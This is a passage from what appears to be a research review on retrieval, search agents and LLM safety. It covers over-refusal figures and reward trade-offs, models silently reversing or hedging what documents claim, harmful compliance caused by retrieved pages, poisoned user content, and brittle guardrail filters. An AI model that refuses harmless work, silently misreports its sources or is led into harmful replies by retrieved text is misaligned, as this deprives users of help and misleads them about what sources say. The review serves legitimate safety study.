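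An and colleagues found that harmless documents made most of their models less safe, but a newer study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear drop in safety in only one of five. The difference may come partly from how each team defined "harmless". An and colleagues looked for paragraphs that seemed unsafe, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked whether the documents answered the particular question. Some of the earlier study's "safe" paragraphs may have contained useful details that did not look dangerous by themselves.

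The questions also differed, because *RAG-Safety-Bench* leaves out requests for specialised advice, such as legal or medical advice, and requests to write harmful content. Legal and financial advice were among Llama-3-8B's weakest areas even without documents, and the speech denying climate change was a request for content. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether retrieval causes the problem with medical and legal advice seen in Sparrow.

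A third set of experiments helps reconcile these results. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, gave eight open models harmful requests with and without real web pages, and had GPT-4o score the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 with no page, 1.72 with an irrelevant page, 2.25 with a relevant page that argued or warned against the harmful act, and 2.91 with a page that directly supported it. The pages that warned against the act often lacked the harmful details in the replies, so the models must have supplied them from memory.

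Three of these models were also in *RAG-Safety-Bench* and behaved similarly there. Pages with warnings raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90 but barely changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The Llama result is weaker evidence, because nearly half of its outputs in this setting contained only a command to fetch the page. Among commercial models, such pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1, but that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.61. Whether a harmless page makes a reply less safe seems to depend heavily on how the model was trained.

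#### How much the judges matter

An and colleagues judged the replies with one classifier, but the three classifiers in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often disagreed, with pairwise kappas of 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of replies about financial crime, while WildGuard flagged 23.0%. Still, all three classifiers showed broadly the same pattern across the four conditions, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact rates.

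Neither study shows how much retrieval affects the leading models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. An and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

### Models that decide what to search for

In these experiments, a program or researcher chose the text that the models received. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested five models that could run their own searches, using either Wikipedia or the open web. They also tried instructing the models to consider ethical and safety concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. The table shows how often each model refused one of the study's two sets of harmful prompts.

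| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |

Every model refused less often when it could search. The instructions restored most of GPT-4o-mini's refusals but did nothing for Mistral or Qwen.

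Refusal rates can exaggerate the danger, because a reply that does not refuse may still be harmless. GPT-4o-mini's average safety score for the same prompts, on a five-point scale, fell from 4.59 to 4.06 with web search, and the instructions raised it to 4.46. Web search made no significant difference to Llama's score when Yu and colleagues gave it 250 harmless prompts.

Search also made GPT-4o-mini's replies more stereotyped. Its score on the BBQ test, where 5 is the least stereotyped, fell from 4.28 without search to 3.37 with web search. Sparrow had guessed more on the same test after reinforcement learning, and the GPT-4o-mini result fits the suspicion that search made it harder to train Sparrow not to use stereotypes.

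In a separate test with Llama, retrieving a single document caused most of the loss of safety. Yu and colleagues then improved the search queries, raising the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7%. Some safety scores improved slightly, but not to the level they had without search.

#### Training to search

Training a model to search well can make it less safe. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of Qwen-2.5-7B on two sets of harmful requests. One version learned to search by a method based on Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers.

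| Version | Harmful replies, Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% |
| One automatic search for every request | 44.3% | 51.0% |
| Model decides whether to search | 29.1% | 27.3% |
| Same, trained for correct answers | 32.4% | 36.3% |
| Same, trained for correct answers and safety | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Automatic search reduced safety the most, probably because it added documents to every harmful request, while a model that controls its own searches can skip them. Being able to search affected a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, much less. Its rate of harmful replies went from 10.5% to 11.8% on one set and from 8.8% to 7.9% on the other.

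On both sets of requests, harmful replies were most common when the model had written an unsafe query. This doesn't prove that the query caused the harmful replies, since a model that would search for something dangerous would probably also explain it.

Models trained to search may look safe in ordinary tests. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that such models usually refused harmful requests about as often as they did before that training, but that this safety was easily broken. They also found that adding a penalty during training could restore it.

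### What defences achieve

If An and colleagues are right about the gap in safety training, then safety training that includes search should help. The last row of the table above shows that it can. Zhan and colleagues mixed about 12,000 harmful requests into roughly 79,000 ordinary questions and trained the model on both by reinforcement learning. Ordinary questions earned a reward for the right answer. For a harmful request, the reward was, in outline,

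0.5 × (score for the reply + 0.01 × scores for the queries).

A safe reply scored from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it was, and an unsafe one scored −1.5. Each safe query scored 1 and each unsafe query scored −3.5, though later queries counted slightly less.

The query scores have a very small weight, but without them the trained model gave harmful replies to 8.9% of requests in the Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark, compared with 2.2% with them. They may help because they identify which step went wrong, like the corrections to individual steps that helped to train BlenderBot 3.

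The safety training did not reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, but it made the model search less often when requests were harmful, from 72.8% of requests in the same benchmark to 21.8%. Part of the safety gain may therefore come from avoiding retrieved text rather than handling it better. The method worked less well on a 3-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful replies to about 15% of requests in both sets.

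The results should also be read with caution because the same language model supplied the safety rewards and judged the final tests, so the trained model may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. Another reason is that the searches covered only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains far less harmful material than the web.

#### Filters

Checking queries or documents without retraining the model did little to reduce harmful replies. Zhan and colleagues tried both on the version trained only for correct answers. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the rate of harmful replies to StrongREJECT prompts from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it to 35.2%. One would expect this if harmless documents can also lead to unsafe replies.

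A filter that checks pages also misses many harmful ones. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of pages that directly supported a harmful act. When given the user's request as well, it flagged 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones, but its decisions depended more on the request than on the page.

Filtering finished replies worked better. After Llama Guard 3 checked them, 5.1% of replies were still harmful with retrieval, compared with 3.6% without it. However, the filter had a high false-positive rate of 21% to 25%.

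Retrieved text can make safety filters less accurate. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as filters on harmful questions, and on replies to them, with and without retrieved Wikipedia text. Adding the text changed 10.9% of verdicts on questions and 8.4% of verdicts on replies. The original verdict had been correct in 72% of the changes on questions and in 64% of a sample of 150 changes on replies. One document was enough to cause most of the changes, and neither more reasoning nor a warning about the added context helped much. Developers could avoid this by showing the filter only the question and the reply, but it then couldn't check whether a harmful detail came from the retrieved text.

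#### Text from strangers

Most of these experiments used pages that nobody had written to influence a model, but on the open web, people can plant text for that purpose. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) points out that many systems instead search a fixed collection that has known sources and that few people can change. This makes planting text harder, though someone has to keep the collection up to date.

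Harmful text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of harmless questions in a test where many of the retrieved passages were harmful.

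## Does safety training cost helpfulness or faithfulness?

More safety training is an obvious response if retrieval makes a model less safe, but it may also make the model refuse harmless questions or misreport sources that contain harmful statements.

### Helpful data against harmless data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* trains a single reward model on two sets of comparisons from Anthropic's raters. One set came from ordinary conversations and the other from the hostile ones described earlier, in which raters picked the more harmful reply.

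The two sets can favor opposite replies to the same request. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. In an ordinary conversation, a rater would probably prefer a reply that lists them. In a hostile conversation, a rater might mark the same list as the more harmful reply, making an evasive answer the preferred one. The reward model then has to infer from the wording which preference applies.

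Despite this conflict, Anthropic's training improved the model's results on almost all of the standard language tests. It also combined well with training in skills such as writing Python.

Glaese and colleagues found a similar tension when they removed parts of Sparrow's training. They trained several versions by reinforcement learning, without search or a choice among drafts, and compared them with the prompted model. Raters liked the version trained only on their preferences much more than the prompted model, but it broke more rules when people tried to provoke it. Adding either hostile conversations or the rule scores to the training reduced rule-breaking. The version with both broke the fewest rules, and raters still clearly preferred it to the prompted model.

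Rewarding helpfulness alone made Sparrow less safe, but rewarding both helpfulness and safety improved on the starting model in both respects. Some trade-off remains, and Glaese and colleagues suggest that future systems should let people adjust the balance when the model is in use, instead of fixing it during training.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It can result from sensible training, because a model often can't tell why someone is asking. Suppose that training gives one point for answering a harmless request, takes away c points for answering a harmful one, and gives nothing for refusing. If p is the chance that the request is harmful, answering earns more than refusing on average only when

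p < 1 ÷ (1 + c).

With c at 9, the model should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of harm. It would then refuse every request just above that threshold, although nearly nine in ten of them would be harmless.

Measured rates of over-refusal vary widely with the model and the test, as the earlier figures for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B suggest. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures for one narrow task, summarising Reddit posts that contain health misinformation. They tested seven models on 328 posts, with and without asking the models to write out their reasoning first.

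| Model | Refused | Refused when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Someone who wants to know what a post claims may well be trying to check it, so most of these refusals probably helped nobody. Four of the seven models almost never refused, which suggests over-refusal on this task is avoidable.

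### Judging the reply instead of the request

A model that can only comply or refuse has no good option when a request might be harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI gave its models a third option. Its earlier models learned to decide mainly from the user's apparent intent. For example, o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the other, which was slightly more suggestive of harm. One of these replies must have been a mistake, because the details were equally dangerous in both cases.

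The newer method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to make its reply safe. It also required a new policy on criminal and dangerous activities. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any request for instructions for wrongdoing, or anything closely resembling one. Under the new one, the test is whether the reply would make harm materially easier. A model may therefore describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but may not give a usable procedure. But if a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

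Training begins in the same way as deliberative alignment, with examples of a model reasoning about the written policy. These examples show three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A serious violation scores 0 for safety and a borderline one scores something in between. A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wider interests with a clear explanation and useful alternatives.

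The invented scores below show the effect for a risky request, with a simple sum for comparison.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Overview with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| Overview with safer alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.7 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

Adding the helpfulness and safety scores, which is closer to Sparrow's reward, gives the dangerous instructions almost as high a total as the refusal. Multiplying the scores gives the dangerous instructions zero, however helpful they are, and the bare refusal a low score.

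#### Results

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues tested two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides safety training. The models responded to about 9,000 safety-related messages from ChatGPT users, and a language model graded the replies.

In the controlled comparison, the new training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and kept safety about the same when it was clearly harmless or clearly malicious. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of request, by 9 percentage points for unclear requests and 10 for malicious ones.

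Outside reviewers also compared replies to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgement of safety, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The new method also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

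#### How much over-refusal it removes

Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain follows from the scale, which gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a reply that offers only safety information, so a model can gain a point by explaining the danger. On harmless requests, where over-refusal is the concern, the controlled comparison found a small but statistically significant gain in helpfulness. The scores don't measure how often either model refused these requests.

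The automated helpfulness scores leave out unsafe replies. A licensed fireworks operator might have preferred o3's full answer to GPT-5's, which withheld the figures and pointed to industry standards and manufacturers' data. If the grader marked o3's answer unsafe, its usefulness to the operator would not count. The outside reviewers compared all the replies and still usually found GPT-5 more helpful, so leaving out unsafe replies can't explain all of GPT-5's improvement.

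Safety did not improve everywhere. In the controlled comparison, the new version was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. They note that their classifier sometimes labelled a request malicious when its purpose was arguably unclear.

Later researchers have tried to improve refusals without retraining the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, aiming to have it refuse the same requests as before but add explanations and constructive alternatives. This could make refusals more useful, but it would do little to reduce over-refusal because the model would still refuse the same requests.

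### When a model disagrees with its source

Users can see when a model refuses, but they may never find out if it agrees to report what a document states and then changes the content. Zahraei and colleagues designed a test to measure how often this happens.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair share a template and differ only in their central claim, which the model should believe in one version and disbelieve in the other. For example, one version concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other on their stomachs. Each attributes its claim to a large study by many institutions, so that the style gives the model no reason to doubt it.

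The pairs fall into three groups. The safety group has 386 pairs on health misinformation, false science and stereotypes. The second group has 248 pairs on mathematics and ordinary facts, such as whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The third has 306 pairs on contested questions in politics, history, morality and science, about which a model should have no firm belief.

The researchers had 22 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, summarise every document in one sentence. Some checkpoints came from different stages of the same model's training. A language model judged the summaries. On a sample of 100, its verdicts on faithfulness always matched the majority of five human raters.

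A summary was faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, even if it added a separate note disputing it. Failures included weakening "confirmed" to "claims", calling the claim false within the summary, refusing to summarise, and reporting the opposite of what the document said. The main measure is

FaithGap = faithful rate on agreeable documents − faithful rate on disagreeable documents.

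After direct preference optimization (DPO), the open model Tulu-3 70B summarised 96.7% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 65.5% of the disagreeable ones, a FaithGap of 31.2 percentage points. Of the 940 pairs, the model was faithful only to the agreeable version in 318 and only to the disagreeable version in 25. The difference of 293 pairs is also 31.2% of the total.

| Model | Agreeable | Disagreeable | FaithGap (points) |
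|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, fine-tuned without safety data | 94.5% | 90.7% | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0% | 83.2% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 |

All 22 gaps were positive. These six are the smallest, the largest and four in between. The models could summarise almost every agreeable document, so lack of skill can't be the cause.

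The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on mathematics and facts, and −0.4 on contested questions. Models therefore seem to change what a document says only when training has given them a firm position on the topic. The result for mathematics and facts also shows that much of the problem is unrelated to safety, because models sometimes override a source with learned information on neutral topics too.

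#### Refusals and reversals

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but more than half of its failures on disagreeable documents were refusals. On safety topics it refused to summarise 46.6% of these documents and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B after DPO reversed the claim in 46.9%. The two models have similar gaps, but Claude's users would usually know they hadn't received a summary, while many of Tulu's would think the document said the opposite of what it did.

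Asking models to reason in writing first often widened the gap in faithfulness between agreeable and disagreeable documents. Llama-3.1-70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. When Claude reasoned first, it summarised only 10.3% of disagreeable documents faithfully and only 42.4% of agreeable ones, partly because it often treated them as parodies or thought experiments. But the gap narrowed slightly in the Tulu-3 models trained with DPO.

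### Which part of training widens the gap?

Four of the models had saved versions from successive stages of training. The table shows the FaithGap after ordinary fine-tuning, after DPO, and after a final round of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Fine-tuning | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

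The gap at least doubled at the DPO stage in all four. On safety topics, Tulu-3 70B's faithful summaries of disagreeable documents fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The failures also became harder to notice. Its silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while its hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data ranks a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse reply. To test this, they gave Tulu 3's reward model pairs of faithful and unfaithful replies written from templates. It scored the faithful reply higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions, but in only 78.6% on safety topics and exactly half on health misinformation. With summaries written by models, it did not significantly favor either kind on safety topics. So the reward model gives weak guidance where faithfulness is most at risk, but these results don't clearly show that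 it rewards distortion.

#### Removing the safety data

A comparison of training stages can't separate the effect of safety examples from the effects of everything else the model learns, so the researchers trained their own models from Llama-3.1-8B with Tulu 3's training data. They trained once with the full data and once without the examples that a language model had flagged for safety behaviour, such as refusals and warnings. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same.

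| Training | Safety score | FaithGap, safety topics | FaithGap, facts and maths | FaithGap, contested | FaithGap, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, full data | 88.2 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuning, no safety data | 49.6 | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, full data | 80.1 | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 48.4 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

After DPO, removing the safety data narrowed the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points but the total gap by only 1.6. Safety topics make up 41% of the documents, so the improvement there reduced the total gap by 3.1 points. A 4.2-point increase in the gap on facts and mathematics added back 1.1 points, and a small change on contested questions added 0.4.

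This is good evidence that safety examples make a model less faithful on safety topics. But about four-fifths of the gap on those topics remained without them, so Zahraei and colleagues' description of them as a primary driver seems too strong. DPO also raised the total gap from 8.7 to 20.2 points when the data contained no flagged safety examples, so something else in the preference data must contribute. One possibility is that people generally prefer correct statements, which would teach a model to correct whatever it reads.

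Removing the safety data did not make the model more capable either. Its average score on tests of general ability fell from 64.3 to 59.1 after DPO. The repeated examples may have contributed to the drop by making the training less varied, but the result does not support the idea that safety data reduces the model's general ability.

### Should a model repeat a dangerous falsehood?

Zahraei and colleagues argue that a model asked what a document claims should not silently change the claim, even if it is as dangerous as saying that babies should sleep on their stomachs. They distinguish this from a request for advice, such as whether to drink bleach, where the model should step in. Someone asking what a document claims may need to correct the author, moderate a website or extract a patient's account from medical notes, which is impossible without knowing what the document says.

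A summary can also count as faithful even if it openly disagrees with the document, so a model doesn't have to endorse false claims to meet the standard. One summary reported a document's claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, noted that this contradicts the scientific evidence, and was counted as faithful.

This answer is convincing for silent reversals, which mislead the reader about the source whatever the model's reason. It is weaker for some other failures. A careful journalist might write that a study "claims" something implausible, but this counts as unfaithful in the test if the document said "confirmed". Refusing to summarise a racist document is unhelpful but doesn't deceive anyone. Asking for a single sentence also leaves little room for a disclaimer, although Gemma-3-27B added one to 24.4% of its summaries of disagreeable documents on safety topics.

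Telling models to report only what the document states made some of them much more faithful. On disagreeable documents, GPT-4o's faithful rate rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, and Claude's from 66.7% to 75.5%. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o turned a claim that any dose of radiation causes immediate death into a finding that refuted it. The instruction made four of the 15 models tested less faithful. Gemma-3-12B's rate fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, because it had often reported the claim and then added a disclaimer, which the instruction forbade. Retraining on rebuilt preference pairs reduced the gap more directly and roughly halved it in one model.

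Models probably reverse claims less often in ordinary use than they did with the artificial documents. Without prior reasoning, 37.2% to 45.7% of summaries of the 328 Reddit posts were unfaithful, depending on the model, but most of these failures were hedges. Across all the tests with these posts, the judge found only two silent reversals in 4,592 replies. The posts had no agreeable versions for comparison, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the failures came from disagreement.

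Zahraei and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions about what each study had concluded, and on safety topics the gap for the 19 open checkpoints averaged 30.6 points. In both versions, each request concerned one document and had no earlier conversation, so neither tested dialogue.

Separating reports from advice would be harder in a conversation. A parent who asks a chatbot with search how a baby should sleep wants advice. If the chatbot retrieves a page that recommends sleeping on the stomach, it should treat the page only as evidence and reject the recommendation. If the parent then asks what that page recommends, a faithful reply has to repeat the dangerous claim, preferably with a warning. The chatbot therefore has to treat the same page differently from one turn to the next, and a test of single summaries can't measure whether it does.

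### When fewer hallucinations mean fewer refusals

Conversely, making a model more truthful can make it less safe. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) applied two existing methods for reducing hallucination to Llama-3-8B, both of which adjust the model's internal activity as it writes. The methods made the model more accurate on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

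To study the effect, the researchers trained a small add-on to the model on false answers. Applying it during use pushes the model towards hallucination, and subtracting it pushes the model away from it. They then varied how strongly they subtracted it. AdvBench and StrongREJECT are sets of harmful requests.

| Push towards truth | Correct on TruthfulQA | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT |
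|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A weak push barely changed either behaviour. The larger gains in accuracy came with a collapse in safety, and even the strongest push left about three quarters of the answers wrong. A push this strong might disrupt many things at once, so these figures alone don't establish that truthfulness and refusal are linked.

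#### Shared parts of the network

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the link in the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They switched off one head at a time and measured how this changed the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer:

influence = fall in ln P(wrong answer) − fall in ln P(right answer).

If switching off a head lowers the first logarithm by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, its influence is 0.4, and the positive sign means that the head favours the wrong answer. The researchers then repeated the procedure with refusals and harmful replies in place of right and wrong answers.

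Many of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals, so pushing the model towards truth weakened both the hallucination heads and the refusal heads. When the researchers suppressed the 20 heads with the most overlap, the model gave many more harmful replies, which confirms that the shared heads matter for refusing. Other ways of reducing hallucination may not weaken these heads. Retrieval, for example, can supply correct facts without changing the network.

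#### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

The same overlap could explain why fine-tuning on harmless data often makes models less safe. As the model gets better at its new task, training may weaken heads that it also needs for refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues tried to prevent this by separating the two functions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find the features in the shared heads that concern refusal. At each step of fine-tuning, they then removed the part of the update that would change those features:

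new update = original update − its component along the refusal features.

In two dimensions, if the original update is (3, 4) and the second number represents refusal, the new update is (3, 0). The model still learns its task, but only in directions that don't affect refusals.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The accuracy column shows the average over seven tests of reasoning and language.

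| Version | Average accuracy | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on only | 76.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With refusals protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The protected model kept nearly all of the accuracy of the best alternative and was as safe as the original. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers, the protected model gave harmful replies to 4.0% of AdvBench requests, compared with 86.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because that method also used 200 harmful requests during fine-tuning.

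The remedy does less to reduce hallucination. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the protected model scored 36.5%, compared with 34.8% before fine-tuning, a much smaller gain than the strong push towards truth produced on its own test. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a model can learn a new task without losing its refusals, but not that it can become much more truthful at the same time. They tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the extra network the method needs may make it impractical for much larger ones.

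## Can one model be trained for all three goals at once?

Training can improve a model on two goals at once, as it did for Sparrow, or improve it on one while making it worse on another. The result depends largely on how developers combine the goals into a training objective.

### Four ways to combine goals

Suppose a program scores each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h), safety (s) and faithfulness (f). Developers can then use:

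- a weighted sum, such as h + 2s + f, in which a high score on one goal makes up for a low score on another;
- a product, h × s × f, which is zero if any one score is zero;
- a limit, such as s ≥ 0.9, which a reply must meet before anything else counts;
- training in stages, which works on one goal after another and relies on the earlier gains lasting.

Sparrow's training reward mostly adds scores. LaMDA removes drafts that fail a safety limit, then ranks the rest by quality. The reward that Yuan and colleagues describe for GPT-5 multiplies helpfulness by safety.

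The choice can decide which reply wins. Suppose a user asks a chatbot with search about combining two medicines. Reply A answers fully from good sources but includes dangerous details about doses. Reply B leaves out those details but adds some advice the sources don't support. Reply C declines to answer and makes no claims, so it cannot misreport anything. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Helpful | Safe | Faithful | Sum | Product |
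|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 0.342 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 2.20 | 0.371 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 0.050 |

Reply A has the highest sum of scores, and reply B has the highest product. B is also chosen if the program picks the most helpful reply with a safety score of at least 0.9. If faithfulness must also reach 0.9, only C, the refusal, qualifies. Minimum scores for safety and faithfulness alone can select an empty answer, because an empty answer rarely falls below them. Also requiring a helpfulness score of at least 0.5 would exclude C and leave the program with nothing to send.

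A weighted sum can also favor refusal. If safety counts about 1.1 times as much as each of the other goals, B scores higher than A, and if it counts more than four times as much, C scores highest.

One reply dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The replies that no other reply dominates form the Pareto frontier. A, B and C are all on it because each beats each of the others on at least one goal. Suppose the model also writes reply D, which scores 0.70, 0.95 and 0.92. D dominates B, has the highest sum (2.57) and product (0.612), and is the most helpful reply that meets both limits. No rule for combining the scores could have selected D if the model had not written it. The same definitions apply to whole models, using their average scores.

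### A limit on average harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built a safety limit into reinforcement learning. Their raters first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked whether it was safe. They then compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply can win on helpfulness and a refusal on harmlessness. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference.

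The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness labels. Comparisons alone determine only the differences between scores, so a limit on the scores would mean little. The harmlessness labels make a limit meaningful by fixing a zero point, with harmful replies scoring above zero and harmless ones below.

Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee for everything a model might write, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem with an explicit limit, d:

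maximise expected helpfulness, subject to expected harm ≤ d.

Training handles the limit through a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = expected helpfulness − λ × (expected harm − d).

The number λ is never negative and sets how heavily harm counts against helpfulness in L. Training adjusts the model to raise L. It also raises λ when average harm is above the limit and lowers λ when harm is below it. Suppose a change to the model would add 1 to expected helpfulness and 0.5 to expected harm. When λ is 1, the change raises L by 0.5, so training favours it, but when λ is 4, the same change lowers L by 1, so training discourages it.

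At any point in training, Dai and colleagues' method uses a weighted sum of helpfulness and harm scores. Developers choose the limit on harm, and training finds the weight. They compared this method with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, which judged the replies, still found smaller improvements than with the adjustable weight.

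Three rounds of this training reduced harmful replies from 53.08% to 2.45% in Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that often complied with harmful requests. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. The second and third rounds added hostile prompts that had succeeded against earlier versions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the adjustable weight alone. The method did not cover conversations longer than a single exchange.

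An average can hide serious failures. If 99 replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a method that aims to meet it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors to Safe RLHF, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs and one that adapts the approach to DPO. Its own method balances helpfulness against harm while the model is in use, without changing the model's parameters.

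Safe RLHF has no separate score for faithfulness. Developers could add a second limit, on unsupported claims, with its own λ. But each new limit pushes the model further toward replies like C, unless it learns to write replies like D.

### Updates that serve two goals

A weighted sum can also fail during training, because a step that improves the total may make one goal worse. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and helpfulness improves fastest when they change in the direction (4, 0), while safety improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1). The effect of a small step on a goal is roughly the step multiplied by that goal's direction, number by number, and added up. A step along the average of the two directions, (1.5, 0.5), changes helpfulness by 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 6, but safety by 1.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = −1. A step of (1, 2) would improve both, with a gain of 4 on helpfulness and 1 on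 safety.

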